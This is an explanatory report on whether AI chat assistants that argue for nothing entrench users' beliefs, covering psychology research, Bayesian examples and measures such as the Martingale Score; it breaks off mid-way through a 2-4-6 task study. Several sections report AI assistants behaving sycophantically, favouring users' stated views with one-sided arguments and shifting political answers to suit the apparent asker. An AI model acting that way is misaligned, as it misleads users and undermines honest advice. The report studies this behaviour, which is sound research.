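# Do AI conversations that argue for nothing entrench users' beliefs, and how can this be measured?

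## What does it mean for a conversation to entrench a belief?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to answer users' messages. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. People consult these assistants about money, work, health and legal trouble. They also ask about contested issues, and usually nobody has told the assistant to persuade them.

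A conversation entrenches a belief, roughly, when the user leaves more confident in a view they already held, although nothing in the conversation gave them good reason to be. The worry is that this may happen even when the AI argues for nothing. The definition needs to be more precise, because a conversation can strengthen a belief in several ways, some of them legitimate. "Belief" here covers both factual claims and what psychologists call attitudes, which are evaluations of a thing or a policy.

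### Four things a conversation can change

Suppose a user, Nadia, thinks her city should close its centre to private cars. She rates her position at 70 on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). Her extremity is 20, the distance between her position and the midpoint of 50. Her certainty is how sure she is that her view is right. A survey has to ask about this separately; say she answers 60 out of 100. Her resistance is how well her view holds up when she later meets evidence against it. A researcher could measure this by giving her an article that argues the other side and seeing how far she moves, say 10 points.

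| Nadia | Position | Extremity | Certainty | Points lost to a counter-article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 70 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| She changes sides | 30 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| She becomes more extreme | 85 | 35 | 60 | 10 |
| She becomes surer | 70 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| She becomes harder to move | 70 | 20 | 60 | 2 |

Extremity depends on position, so it cannot change unless the number does. But Nadia can switch sides without becoming more extreme, or the reverse. DeMarree, Petty and colleagues make the same distinction in *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*. They add that a person may hold a nearly neutral view very firmly, or an extreme one so loosely that it changes easily.

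Certainty is a judgement about one's own view, and it can change while the view stays the same. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Tormala and Petty asked people to argue against a message. Everyone got the same message, but some believed its arguments were strong and others believed they were weak. Nobody's attitude moved towards the message, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments ended up more certain of their views than the rest, a difference that a survey of positions alone would have missed.

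Certainty and resistance to change usually rise together, but not always. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports three experiments comparing people whose feelings about something all pointed one way with people whose feelings were mixed. Greater certainty amplified whatever effect an attitude already tended to have, rather than always strengthening the attitude. Resistance also differs from persistence, because a view that nobody attacks can last for years and then give way at the first challenge. A survey a month after a conversation therefore measures resistance only if it includes a challenge.

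### When is a stronger belief a worse one?

Persuasion moves a person's belief towards a position that the message or assistant favours, wherever the person began. If an assistant successfully argues for car-free centres, Nadia goes up from 70, and so does a neighbour who started at 30. Reinforcement is any strengthening of a belief the person already held, so Nadia might go up while the neighbour goes down. Polarization occurs when people who began on opposite sides move further apart. Reinforcement can occur without polarization, since Nadia and the neighbour could both become surer of their views without changing position.

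Someone who is right and learns good evidence should become surer. Suppose Nadia thinks it 70 per cent likely that closing the centre would reduce asthma attacks, and the assistant describes a sound trial from a similar city that found a reduction. Such a trial would find one 80 per cent of the time if closures work and 20 per cent of the time if they do not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, her new probability should be (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 90 per cent. Now suppose the assistant had only restated her own argument in better prose. It could have done that whether or not closures work, so she should stay at 70 per cent. If she goes to 90 anyway, the extra 20 points are entrenchment, which is reinforcement beyond what the evidence received warrants. Entrenchment can appear as greater certainty, greater extremity or greater resistance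 to counter-evidence.

A questionnaire before and after the conversation would show the same rise in both cases. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which studies entrenchment in language models' own reasoning, notes that in a single example, a justified update in favour of a prior view is hard to tell from a biased one. It therefore defines entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update towards one's existing leaning regardless of evidence.

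Polarization is not proof of entrenchment either, because it can be rational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol, and both become more confident in their opposite diagnoses. Suppose high cholesterol points to the first disease in patients with low blood sugar and to the second in patients with high blood sugar. Doctors with different expectations about the patient's blood sugar should then interpret the result differently. Nadia and her neighbour could also rationally move further apart after reading the same traffic study if they started with different beliefs about who paid for it.

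Dorst's *Rational Polarization* sets out a limit to that defence. The doctors could not have known beforehand which way they would move, because the test might have come back low and pushed each of them towards the other's diagnosis. On the standard Bayesian account, a rational person cannot expect new evidence to shift their belief in a particular direction; if they could, they should have shifted already. So a steady drift towards the side people started on, across many people and questions, looks suspicious. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues, which regresses belief change on prior belief, is meant to detect this drift.

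Dorst thinks the standard account is too strict. Suppose people see a row of letters and blanks and are asked whether any word fits it. Those who find a word become certain that one exists, while those who find none should stay near 50 per cent, since they may have missed one. Average confidence predictably rises even though nobody has reasoned badly. Dorst argues that the same can happen with arguments when the flaws on one side are easier to recognize than the flaws on the other. If so, a predictable drift in average confidence is a reason to suspect entrenchment, but someone still has to examine what the conversation contained.

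Another difficulty with questions of value is that no formula gives the right level of confidence. We can still ask whether the user encountered a consideration they had not weighed before or only heard their own view repeated.

### Four kinds of instruction

A non-advocating conversation is one in which nobody has instructed the assistant to move the user towards any position. Such a conversation may still affect the user's beliefs. The term covers several set-ups.

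The default assistant, a model without added instructions to agree, disagree or persuade, is the closest to everyday use. For example, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked people to discuss policy proposals with one of six widely used models.

Researchers can instead tell an assistant to be balanced. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model write one short paragraph from each side of an issue and close by acknowledging the trade-offs. A similar-sounding prompt in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of AI persuasion, gives the assistant the role "not to persuade or challenge the user but to facilitate thoughtful discussion". An assistant that follows this prompt may leave out objections that a balanced one would have to supply, so it is a doubtful substitute for a neutral assistant in studies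 of whether conversations reinforce beliefs.

Conlon and Schwardmann included an assistant told to agree with the user, whichever side the user took, alongside a default assistant and a group that had no chat. This report counts the agreeing assistant as non-advocating because its instructions don't specify a position, but results from it may not apply to the products people use.

Conversations in which the assistant is told to persuade users of a particular stance fall outside the definition and serve only for comparison. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, the model had to persuade British adults of a stance the researchers had chosen in advance, using one of eight strategies.

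### Influence without an instruction to persuade

An AI can change people's beliefs without being told to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this on people who believed conspiracy theories. One version of the AI had no stated aim of persuading anyone but could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments. It reduced belief by 11.6 points on average, and the researchers detected no difference between it and the version told to persuade. The version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did credibly worse. The change in belief came mostly from the content of the conversation, and any assistant that answers questions supplies content.

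An assistant given no stance can also push people in a consistent direction. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people, most of whom talked aloud for about ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. With no stance assigned, the model shifted opinion towards "not far enough" by 0.37 points on an 11-point scale, compared with people who only recorded their own views. When the researchers told it to hold that position, the shift was 0.96 points. By this report's definitions, the smaller shift is also persuasion.

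One likely source is political lean. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 contested issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's default answers earned average approval of 0.72 from the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 from the more conservative side, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 for the balanced answers. Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned the same way by smaller margins, and Grok hardly leaned. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that many earlier findings of a left lean came from tests that force a model to pick an option, and may reflect that format. This objection applies less to Stray and colleagues' study, because its participants read free-form answers. However, approval of an answer is not evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

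The other source is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, or to favour the views they have expressed. Many researchers use a narrower definition, in which a sycophantic answer matches the user's beliefs at the expense of truth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces that definition to Sharma and colleagues. This report uses the wider one because contested questions often have no agreed truth to measure against. The wider definition covers distinct behaviours, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that agreement and praise can each occur without the other.

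Default assistants often do this. Frantzi and colleagues used another model as the judge and found sycophancy in 98 per cent of the conversations without an assigned stance. The default assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gave 63 per cent more arguments for the side the user was leaning towards than against it.

A model's political lean can also be confused with sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. That shift was eight times as large as the leftward shift when the person appeared to be a progressive Democrat. If a user shares the model's lean, lean and sycophancy have effects in the same direction, so ordinary persuasion can be mistaken for reinforcement. The two effects oppose each other when the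 user leans the other way.

### Why assistants tend to agree

The usual explanation is training on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers tune the assistant to score well on those predictions. People like being agreed with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

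*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how tuning can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree in the assistant. In the idealized case, tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the predicted approval and β is how hard the developer optimizes, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If half of a model's answers endorse the user's view, and those answers all score one point higher than the rest, the endorsing share rises to 73 per cent when β is 1 and to 88 per cent when β is 2.

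RLHF is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. After learning from example conversations but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. Companies may train their larger products much harder on approval, so this result does not rule out RLHF as a cause of sycophancy in those products. But it suggests that some sycophancy comes from the text and example answers that models learn from first.

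### Why research on persuasion does not answer the question

Most experiments on AI and opinion measure how far a model can move people when it argues for a position. They average everyone's movement towards that position, which is the right way to measure persuasion but can miss entrenchment completely. Suppose Nadia's agreement with a claim goes from 70 to 80 out of 100 after a conversation, and her neighbour's goes from 30 to 20. Their average stays at 50, so a persuasion study would report no effect, although they are now 60 points apart instead of 40. To detect this change, a study has to measure the own-side shift, which is how far each person moves towards the side they started on. Here it is 10 points. The own-side shift still doesn't show whether either of them learned something that justified the move.

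## How can users strengthen their own beliefs while talking to a neutral assistant?

Users can move further toward the side they already favor with little help from the assistant. Even if the assistant gives balanced, accurate answers and never flatters, the user still decides how to word their view, what to ask, which parts of the answer to trust and whether to argue back. Psychologists have studied each of these steps for decades, mostly without AI, and some of the best-known effects they found have shrunk or vanished in later tests.

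### Thinking about a view and putting it into words

Before Nadia gets an answer about car-free centres, she has to think about them and type a message. In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that thinking briefly about something, with no new information, tends to make people's feelings about it more extreme. Psychologists call this the mere thought effect.

In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) gave 64 students cards that each described an invented person in four or eight adjectives. The students rated how much they liked each person from −7 to +7. The experimenters then picked people whom a student had rated 3 or 4 points from neutral and showed the student those cards again. After each card was taken away, the student spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or answering general-knowledge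 questions. After thinking, 52.3 per cent of ratings had become more extreme, compared with 39.1 per cent after the questions. Thinking polarized both likes and dislikes, so it moved students further toward the side they already held rather than moving them all in the same direction.

Tesser and Cowan suspected that thinking brings up new ideas that fit the first impression. A short description leaves more room for such ideas, and thinking did make a clear difference when the description had four adjectives but almost none when it had eight. However, students who had been thinking wrote down no more ideas that fitted their first impression than distracted students did. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, explored the possibility that time to think changes how people regard their own thoughts as well as how many they have.

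Stating a view may work in a similar way. When Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) had people express the same attitudes repeatedly, the attitudes became more extreme, as Brauer (1995) recounts, although earlier work by Powell and Fazio had not found this. Giving reasons seems to matter more. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to political questions and then showed them the altered versions. People corrected only half of the alterations. Their attitudes later shifted toward the altered answers, and the change was still present a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for "their" answers, even though they had received no evidence for the views they moved toward.

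None of these experiments used an AI. People can also state, restate and defend a position in a chat, so the effect could easily occur there too, but the assistant's replies may interrupt it. *Designed to Agree*, an essay on chatbot design, describes an experiment in which people talked with a receptive chatbot that paraphrased what they said and asked them questions. Their views became less extreme, and they were more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them.

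Mere thought also makes studies of AI harder to interpret. If researchers compare people who chatted with people who did nothing, any polarization from thinking about the topic will look like an effect of the assistant. Frantzi and colleagues partly avoided this problem because their comparison group recorded their views aloud.

### Asking the question that fits the belief

Next, the user has to ask a question. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha described people's habit of testing a hypothesis by looking at cases where they expect it to hold, which they called the positive test strategy. For example, someone who suspects red wine gives her migraines will think back over the evenings when she drank it.

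Klayman and Ha argued that a positive test is often a good way to discover a mistake. Suppose a user drinks red wine on 10 per cent of evenings, has migraines on 10 per cent, and thinks these are the same evenings, but she drinks without a migraine on 4 per cent of all evenings and has a migraine without wine on another 4 per cent. If she checks a random wine evening, she has a 4 in 10 chance of finding a counterexample. If she checks a random evening without wine, her chance is 4 in 90. Checking a wine evening, which is the positive test, is therefore nine times as likely to show that she is wrong.

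The strategy works badly when the hypothesis is too narrow. If every kind of alcohol gives her migraines, each red-wine evening will seem to confirm that red wine is the culprit. (Researchers have since run the standard laboratory version of this problem, the 2-4-6 number task, with chatbots.)

A positive test is also useless if it cannot fail. Someone who suspects that wine causes their migraines may drink wine and not get one, but a user who asks an assistant for the benefits of rent control will almost always be given some, whether or not the policy does more good than harm. In 1995, Zuckerman and colleagues described a similar problem in interviews. Interviewers ask questions to which a yes would confirm their hypothesis, and the other person tends to say yes.

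*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, on how people can strengthen their own beliefs when they look things up. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, then wrote the terms they would type into Google. Between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The direction of the lean correlated weakly with people's prior beliefs, at 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of these people said they had wanted to confirm what they already believed, so people can search this way without wanting to be proved right.

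Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search terms slanted in opposite directions, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics and 1,658 people, beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. The wording alone did not cause this, since beliefs did not differ when 251 people saw identical results under different search terms.

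The same thing happened with AI-written answers. Another 774 people read a ChatGPT answer to one of two opposite queries. Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. The researchers also replicated the effect for caffeine with Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing search. But the people in the ChatGPT study read a single ready-made answer to a query somebody else had written, so the strength of the effect in a conversation is unknown.

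The large effects of assigned queries also overstate how much most people's own search terms strengthen their beliefs. Leung and Urminsky measured 751 people's beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. Some people used their own search terms, and the rest used "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards among people who used their own terms, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the broad term. The slant of people's own terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64.

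These figures also give a rough Martingale Score, the slope that relates changes in belief to prior belief. Subtracting one from each slope gives −0.36 for people's own terms and −0.45 for the broad term. Both are negative, so on average people moved back from their starting positions, though some of that movement is probably noise, since an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one whatever happens in between. Narrow queries in this study left people less corrected than they might have been, but did not make them more extreme. Leung and Urminsky did not report how certain people felt.

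### Follow-up questions about rent control

A conversation gives the user many chances to ask a narrow question. Suppose Marcus, who rents a flat, thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that rent control would leave people in his city better off. He asks an assistant about it and gets three points on each side. The points in favour are that tenants avoid sudden rent increases, stay close to their jobs and keep their neighbours. The points against are that owners sell flats instead of letting them, owners spend less on repairs, and newcomers struggle to find a place.

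Marcus then asks how rent control helps older tenants, what it does for children's schooling and whether it reduces evictions. Each answer adds two more points in favour. He finishes with nine points for rent control and three against, all accurate.

This is selective elaboration, which means developing one side of a question at greater length than the other. Here the user's questions cause it. Research on rent control offers plenty of material for both sides. In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (2019), Diamond, McQuade and Qian found that rent control in San Francisco made tenants 20 per cent less likely to move, and that the landlords it affected cut the supply of rental housing by 15 per cent. Marcus's follow-up questions would bring up the result about tenants but not the one about supply.

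Suppose each point in favour multiplies his odds by 1.5 and each point against divides them by 1.5. His starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The first answer doesn't change them, because its three points on each side cancel out. The six additional points raise them to 1.5 × 1.5⁶, or about 17 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent.

But if Marcus had asked about the costs of rent control, he would have received six arguments against it. If those would have been just as good, then the arguments he received reflect his questions, and he has learned nothing new from them about the balance of the evidence. He should stay at 60 per cent, and his rise of 34 percentage points is entrenchment. He has probably also double-counted, because the benefits for older tenants, schoolchildren and people at risk of eviction all come partly from tenants being able to stay where they are.

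The user could still have learned something. He should become somewhat more confident if the points in favour were much stronger than he had expected, or if he had good reason to think the assistant would struggle to find equally strong ones on the other side. To judge whether more confidence is justified, someone has to compare what he heard with what equally probing questions about the other side would have produced, not just count the points in the transcript.

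People can partly correct for the bias in their own questions. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Normally, the two groups' beliefs ended up 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale. The gap fell to 0.87 when the researchers first asked people to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. In a separate study of 130 people, searching again did not help. Their final beliefs tracked their original ones at least as closely after two searches as after one.

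The range of perspectives in an answer also affects users' beliefs. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot their own question about age and mental ability. One version of the chatbot gave the most relevant answer, while the other covered several perspectives at the same length. People who got the broader answers held views of ageing that were 0.58 points more positive, and found the answers just as useful. The study compared the two groups' average beliefs, so it does not show whether broad answers keep people from strengthening their existing beliefs. Each person also asked only one question.

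Some users ask for only one side of an issue. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, had 937 American adults seek information from ChatGPT on topics such as immigration and artificial sweeteners. One person who liked a particular sweetener wanted "convincing information to tell others how awful artificial sweeteners are". Another asked ChatGPT to put itself in the shoes of someone against immigration. The researchers gave everyone an imaginary social situation to prepare for, which may have encouraged such requests. They also counted prompting techniques rather than one-sided questions. To test selective elaboration experimentally, researchers would need to code every follow-up for the side it explores and then randomize which follow-ups people ask.

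### Judging a balanced answer

Even if Marcus had asked about both sides, he might not have treated them equally. The classic study of this problem is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers recruited 48 students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether executions deter murder. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For some students the researchers swapped the two results, so neither conclusion always had the better method behind it.

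Students found the study that supported their own side more convincing and better conducted, which is called biased assimilation. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty reported being more in favour of it than before, and opponents reported being more against it.

It can be rational to doubt an unwelcome study. If a friend measures your kitchen table and says it is nine metres long, you have good reason to doubt the measurement. But this reasoning does not justify becoming more extreme after two equally good studies disagree. Suppose such studies are right 70 per cent of the time. If the death penalty deters murder, the probability that the first study finds deterrence and the second does not is 0.7 × 0.3. If it does not deter murder, the probability is 0.3 × 0.7. These are equal, so the two results together should not change anyone's belief, even though each side may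 reasonably suspect that the study contradicting its view is the faulty one.

Lord, Ross and Lepper's finding of biased ratings has held up better than their finding of polarization. They asked students to report how their attitudes had changed rather than measuring those attitudes twice. In 1993, Miller and colleagues found polarization in people's reports of their own change, but not when they compared people's ratings before and after. In three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, Guess and Coppock found that people with opposing views tended to move in the same direction when they got the same information (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2020).

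One explanation for such results is that participants did not care enough about the topics. *Confronting Core Issues* (2023) addressed this by asking people which issues were most important to them. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments about those issues, and each person received a random mixture of arguments for and against their position. Three studies found no attitude polarization. Of these tests, this one most closely resembles a balanced answer from an AI assistant, although people read the arguments instead of discussing them.

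Most of this research tracks people's positions rather than their certainty, so it doesn't rule out that balanced answers can entrench users. Somebody could read three good points on each side, dismiss the unwelcome ones and keep the same position with greater certainty. Leung and Urminsky found that broader information changed beliefs about caffeine and ageing, but they expected smaller changes on politically polarized questions, where people have stronger motives to resist.

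### Arguing with an assistant that disagrees

A neutral assistant sometimes has to tell users that they are wrong. According to a popular theory, this can backfire and make people believe the false claim more strongly. Much of that theory's influence comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In the study, some participants read a news article followed by a correction stating that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Conservatives who saw the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq did have them.

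In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter looked for the same pattern across 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants. No correction reliably produced it. People usually moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own party.

A claim that backfire is more common with chatbots rests on weak evidence. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 336 Americans to a neutral chatbot or to one that argued for higher or lower defence spending. Among conservatives who talked with the chatbot arguing for cuts, 12 of 35 came to favour more spending, which Wise and colleagues interpret as backfire. But 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked with the neutral chatbot also came to favour more spending. With groups this small, a difference of three people could easily be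 chance. The count of 12 is also doubtful, because the paper elsewhere describes eight of them as having "selected a lower spending preference".

The paper also says that over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot arguing for more spending reinforced their positions, but its table shows that 52 per cent of them did not change their answer. Another 11 per cent moved towards lower spending, compared with 13 per cent after the neutral chatbot. The neutral conversations had little effect. Among liberals, 74 per cent kept the same answer, and as many moved towards higher spending as towards lower spending.

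Other studies have found that talking to a chatbot can weaken users' beliefs. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published in Tech Policy Press, reports that conversations with ChatGPT lowered people's certainty in false beliefs, but not in those about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID vaccines. *Just the Facts* found that an AI with no stated aim of persuading anyone reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

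Backfire, however, concerns a person's position rather than their certainty. In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), Tormala and Petty found that people grew surer of their views after resisting arguments they believed were strong. They proposed that people notice their own resistance and infer that if they could answer a strong attack, they must be right. In the same experiments, people who had become surer in this way were also better at resisting a later attack. But in 2006, Tormala, Clarkson and Petty found that people lost certainty when they resisted a message but thought their own counterarguments were poor.

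Someone who has heard the best case against their view and found a good answer can reasonably hold that view with somewhat more confidence. But in Tormala and Petty's experiment, the difference in confidence came from how the arguments were labeled, not from how well people answered them.

A chat with an AI could make users more certain of a belief by letting them feel they have defended it successfully. Suppose Marcus supports rent control and asks for the strongest objections to it. He types a weak reply, and the assistant answers, "That's a fair point." He may feel that he has beaten a very well-informed opponent. An experiment could test this by varying whether the assistant concedes, holds its ground or explains what is wrong with the reply, and by measuring users' certainty separately from their position.

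*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports a related experiment in which 440 people received AI advice that disagreed with their own judgement. Their confidence fell, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice, which is the opposite of growing surer after successful resistance. However, participants chose whether to accept the advice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Rejecting a recommendation also differs from refuting an argument, because the person still disagrees with a machine that might be right and lacks the satisfaction of having answered it.

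### Explaining how a policy works

Most of the mechanisms described so far would make users more certain or more extreme, but asking people to explain themselves might do the opposite. People tend to overestimate how well they understand everyday things, such as zips and toilets, and they discover the gaps when they try to explain step by step how these things work. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

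*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to politics. Participants rated their positions on policies such as a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and merit pay for teachers, then explained in detail how a policy would produce its effects. Afterwards they rated their own understanding lower and took less extreme positions. People who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. Asking a user "why do you support rent control?" may therefore have a different effect from asking "how exactly would rent control lower rents?"

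The moderation that Fernbach and colleagues found has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. As in the original study, explaining a policy made people less confident that they understood it, but it did not make their positions less extreme. Realizing that you cannot explain a policy gives you a reason to be less certain about it, but people can evidently admit the gap in their understanding and keep their position.

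These experiments required people to write the explanation themselves. In a typical chat, the user asks how rent control works and the assistant explains it, so the user never has to discover what they don't know. Looking things up may even strengthen the illusion. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that people asked to search the internet for explanations to everyday questions then rated themselves better able to answer questions on unrelated topics than people who had not searched. That study used web search, not an assistant, and measured how much people thought they knew, not their political attitudes. A comparable test with an assistant would have some users explain the policy before reading the assistant's answer and others only read the answer, then compare how certain the two groups are.

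## How can an assistant raise certainty just by choosing what to mention?

Marcus became surer about rent control because he kept asking about its benefits. An assistant can produce the same imbalance even if he asks only one fair question. Suppose he asks whether rent control would leave people in his city better off, and mentions that he thinks it would. The assistant could make dozens of true points in reply, but has room for about five. If it picks five that mostly support his view, he can come away much more certain, even though every sentence was accurate and none flattered him.

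### Four points for and one against

Marcus again starts at 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. For simplicity, suppose each supporting point doubles his odds and each opposing point halves them. The assistant gives four points in favour and one against, so his odds become 1.5 × 2⁴ ÷ 2 = 12 to 1, a probability of about 92 per cent. Even five points in favour and three against, close to the balance Conlon and Schwardmann found in a default assistant's advice, would take him to 86 per cent.

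Marcus has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but he is mistaken about where the points came from. Doubling the odds is right if he comes across points at random, and two thirds of them would favour rent control if it works but only one third if it doesn't. But if the assistant would have found four supporting points and one opposing point for anyone who said they were in favour, he should stay at 60 per cent, as with his one-sided follow-up questions. The extra 32 percentage points are then entrenchment.

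He might still learn a little, because a truthful assistant can only use points that exist. Suppose it looks through ten true points and mentions one that supports his view if it finds any. It will almost always find one if rent control works, and 98 per cent of the time if rent control doesn't. A supporting point should therefore multiply his odds by about 1.02 instead of 2. An opposing point from this assistant would be strong evidence against his view, since it would mean that all ten points went against it. The more arguments there are on a subject, the less a supporting one should move him, and contested questions usually have many.

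### Evidence from the world and evidence chosen to fit

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out the general case. Their user has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, at random in proportion to these probabilities, so she names a hypothesis that she considers 60 per cent likely 60 per cent of the time. She tells the chatbot her hypothesis, receives a new piece of data, d₁, and updates by Bayes' rule:

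p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(d₁ | h) is how likely d₁ would be if h were true.

An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and draws its data from whatever process is really at work in the world. After n messages, the logarithm of the user's belief in h is, apart from a constant that is the same for every hypothesis:

log p(h | d₀) + log p(d₁ | h) + log p(d₂ | h) + … + log p(dₙ | h)

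The first term is her starting belief, which stays fixed while the rest of the sum keeps growing. With enough messages, the rest approaches n times the average of log p(d | h) over the data the world produces. That average is highest for the hypothesis whose predictions best match the world. So if the true hypothesis is among those she considers possible, her belief in it approaches 100 per cent, even if she doubted it at first.

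A sycophantic chatbot draws its data from p(d | h*), the distribution the user would see if her hypothesis, h*, were true. She doesn't know this and updates as if the chatbot's examples were a fair sample. Because h* predicts these data best, her belief in it approaches 100 per cent as she sees more of them, whether or not h* is true. This happens even if she has no wish to be right and no bias in favour of her own view.

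One might expect the average belief of many such users to rise as well, but it stays exactly where it was. To find the average, multiply each possible new belief by the probability that a user receives the data leading to it, then add up the results:

Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ over h′ of p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × [ Σ over h* of p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀) ]

The first bracket is Bayes' rule written out in full. The second is the probability that the chatbot sends d₁, given that users name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. This probability equals the denominator of the first bracket, so the two cancel and leave the sum of p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) over all possible data. Since the probabilities of all possible data given h add up to one, the sum equals p(h | d₀), the belief users started with.

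Suppose 150 people, like Marcus, think it 60 per cent likely that rent control helps. By the rule above, 90 of them tell the assistant that rent control helps and 60 say that it doesn't. The assistant replies to each with one point, which fits the stated view two times out of three.

| Stated view | People | Get a point in favour | Get a point against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control helps | 90 | 60 | 30 |
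| It does not help | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| Belief afterwards that it helps | | 75% | 43% |

The average belief is still 60 per cent, because 80 people at 75 per cent balance 70 people at 43 per cent. If the conversations go on long enough, about 90 people will be practically certain that rent control helps and about 60 practically certain that it doesn't, and the average will still be 60 per cent. Nobody will have learned anything about rent control, because no message depended on what rent control does.

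The average stays the same only on the assumption that people state a view in proportion to how much they believe it. Someone who thinks rent control is 60 per cent likely to help will more plausibly say he is in favour every time. In that case 100 of the 150 people get a supporting point and 50 an opposing one, and the average rises from 60 to 64 per cent after a single message. The Martingale Score measures average drift towards the side people already leaned to, so it would be positive if everyone stated the view they leaned towards, but zero if people stated views in proportion to their beliefs, even while every one of them was becoming certain.

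### Finding a rule for three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In Wason's version, they propose further triples themselves and mostly choose ones that fit their current guess, which is the positive test strategy. In the new version, the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supplied every further triple, so any bias in the examples came from the assistant.

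In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a triple, wrote down what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The real rule was that all three numbers are even. Many natural guesses, such as "even numbers that go up by 2", are too narrow, so every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule and doesn't reveal the mistake.

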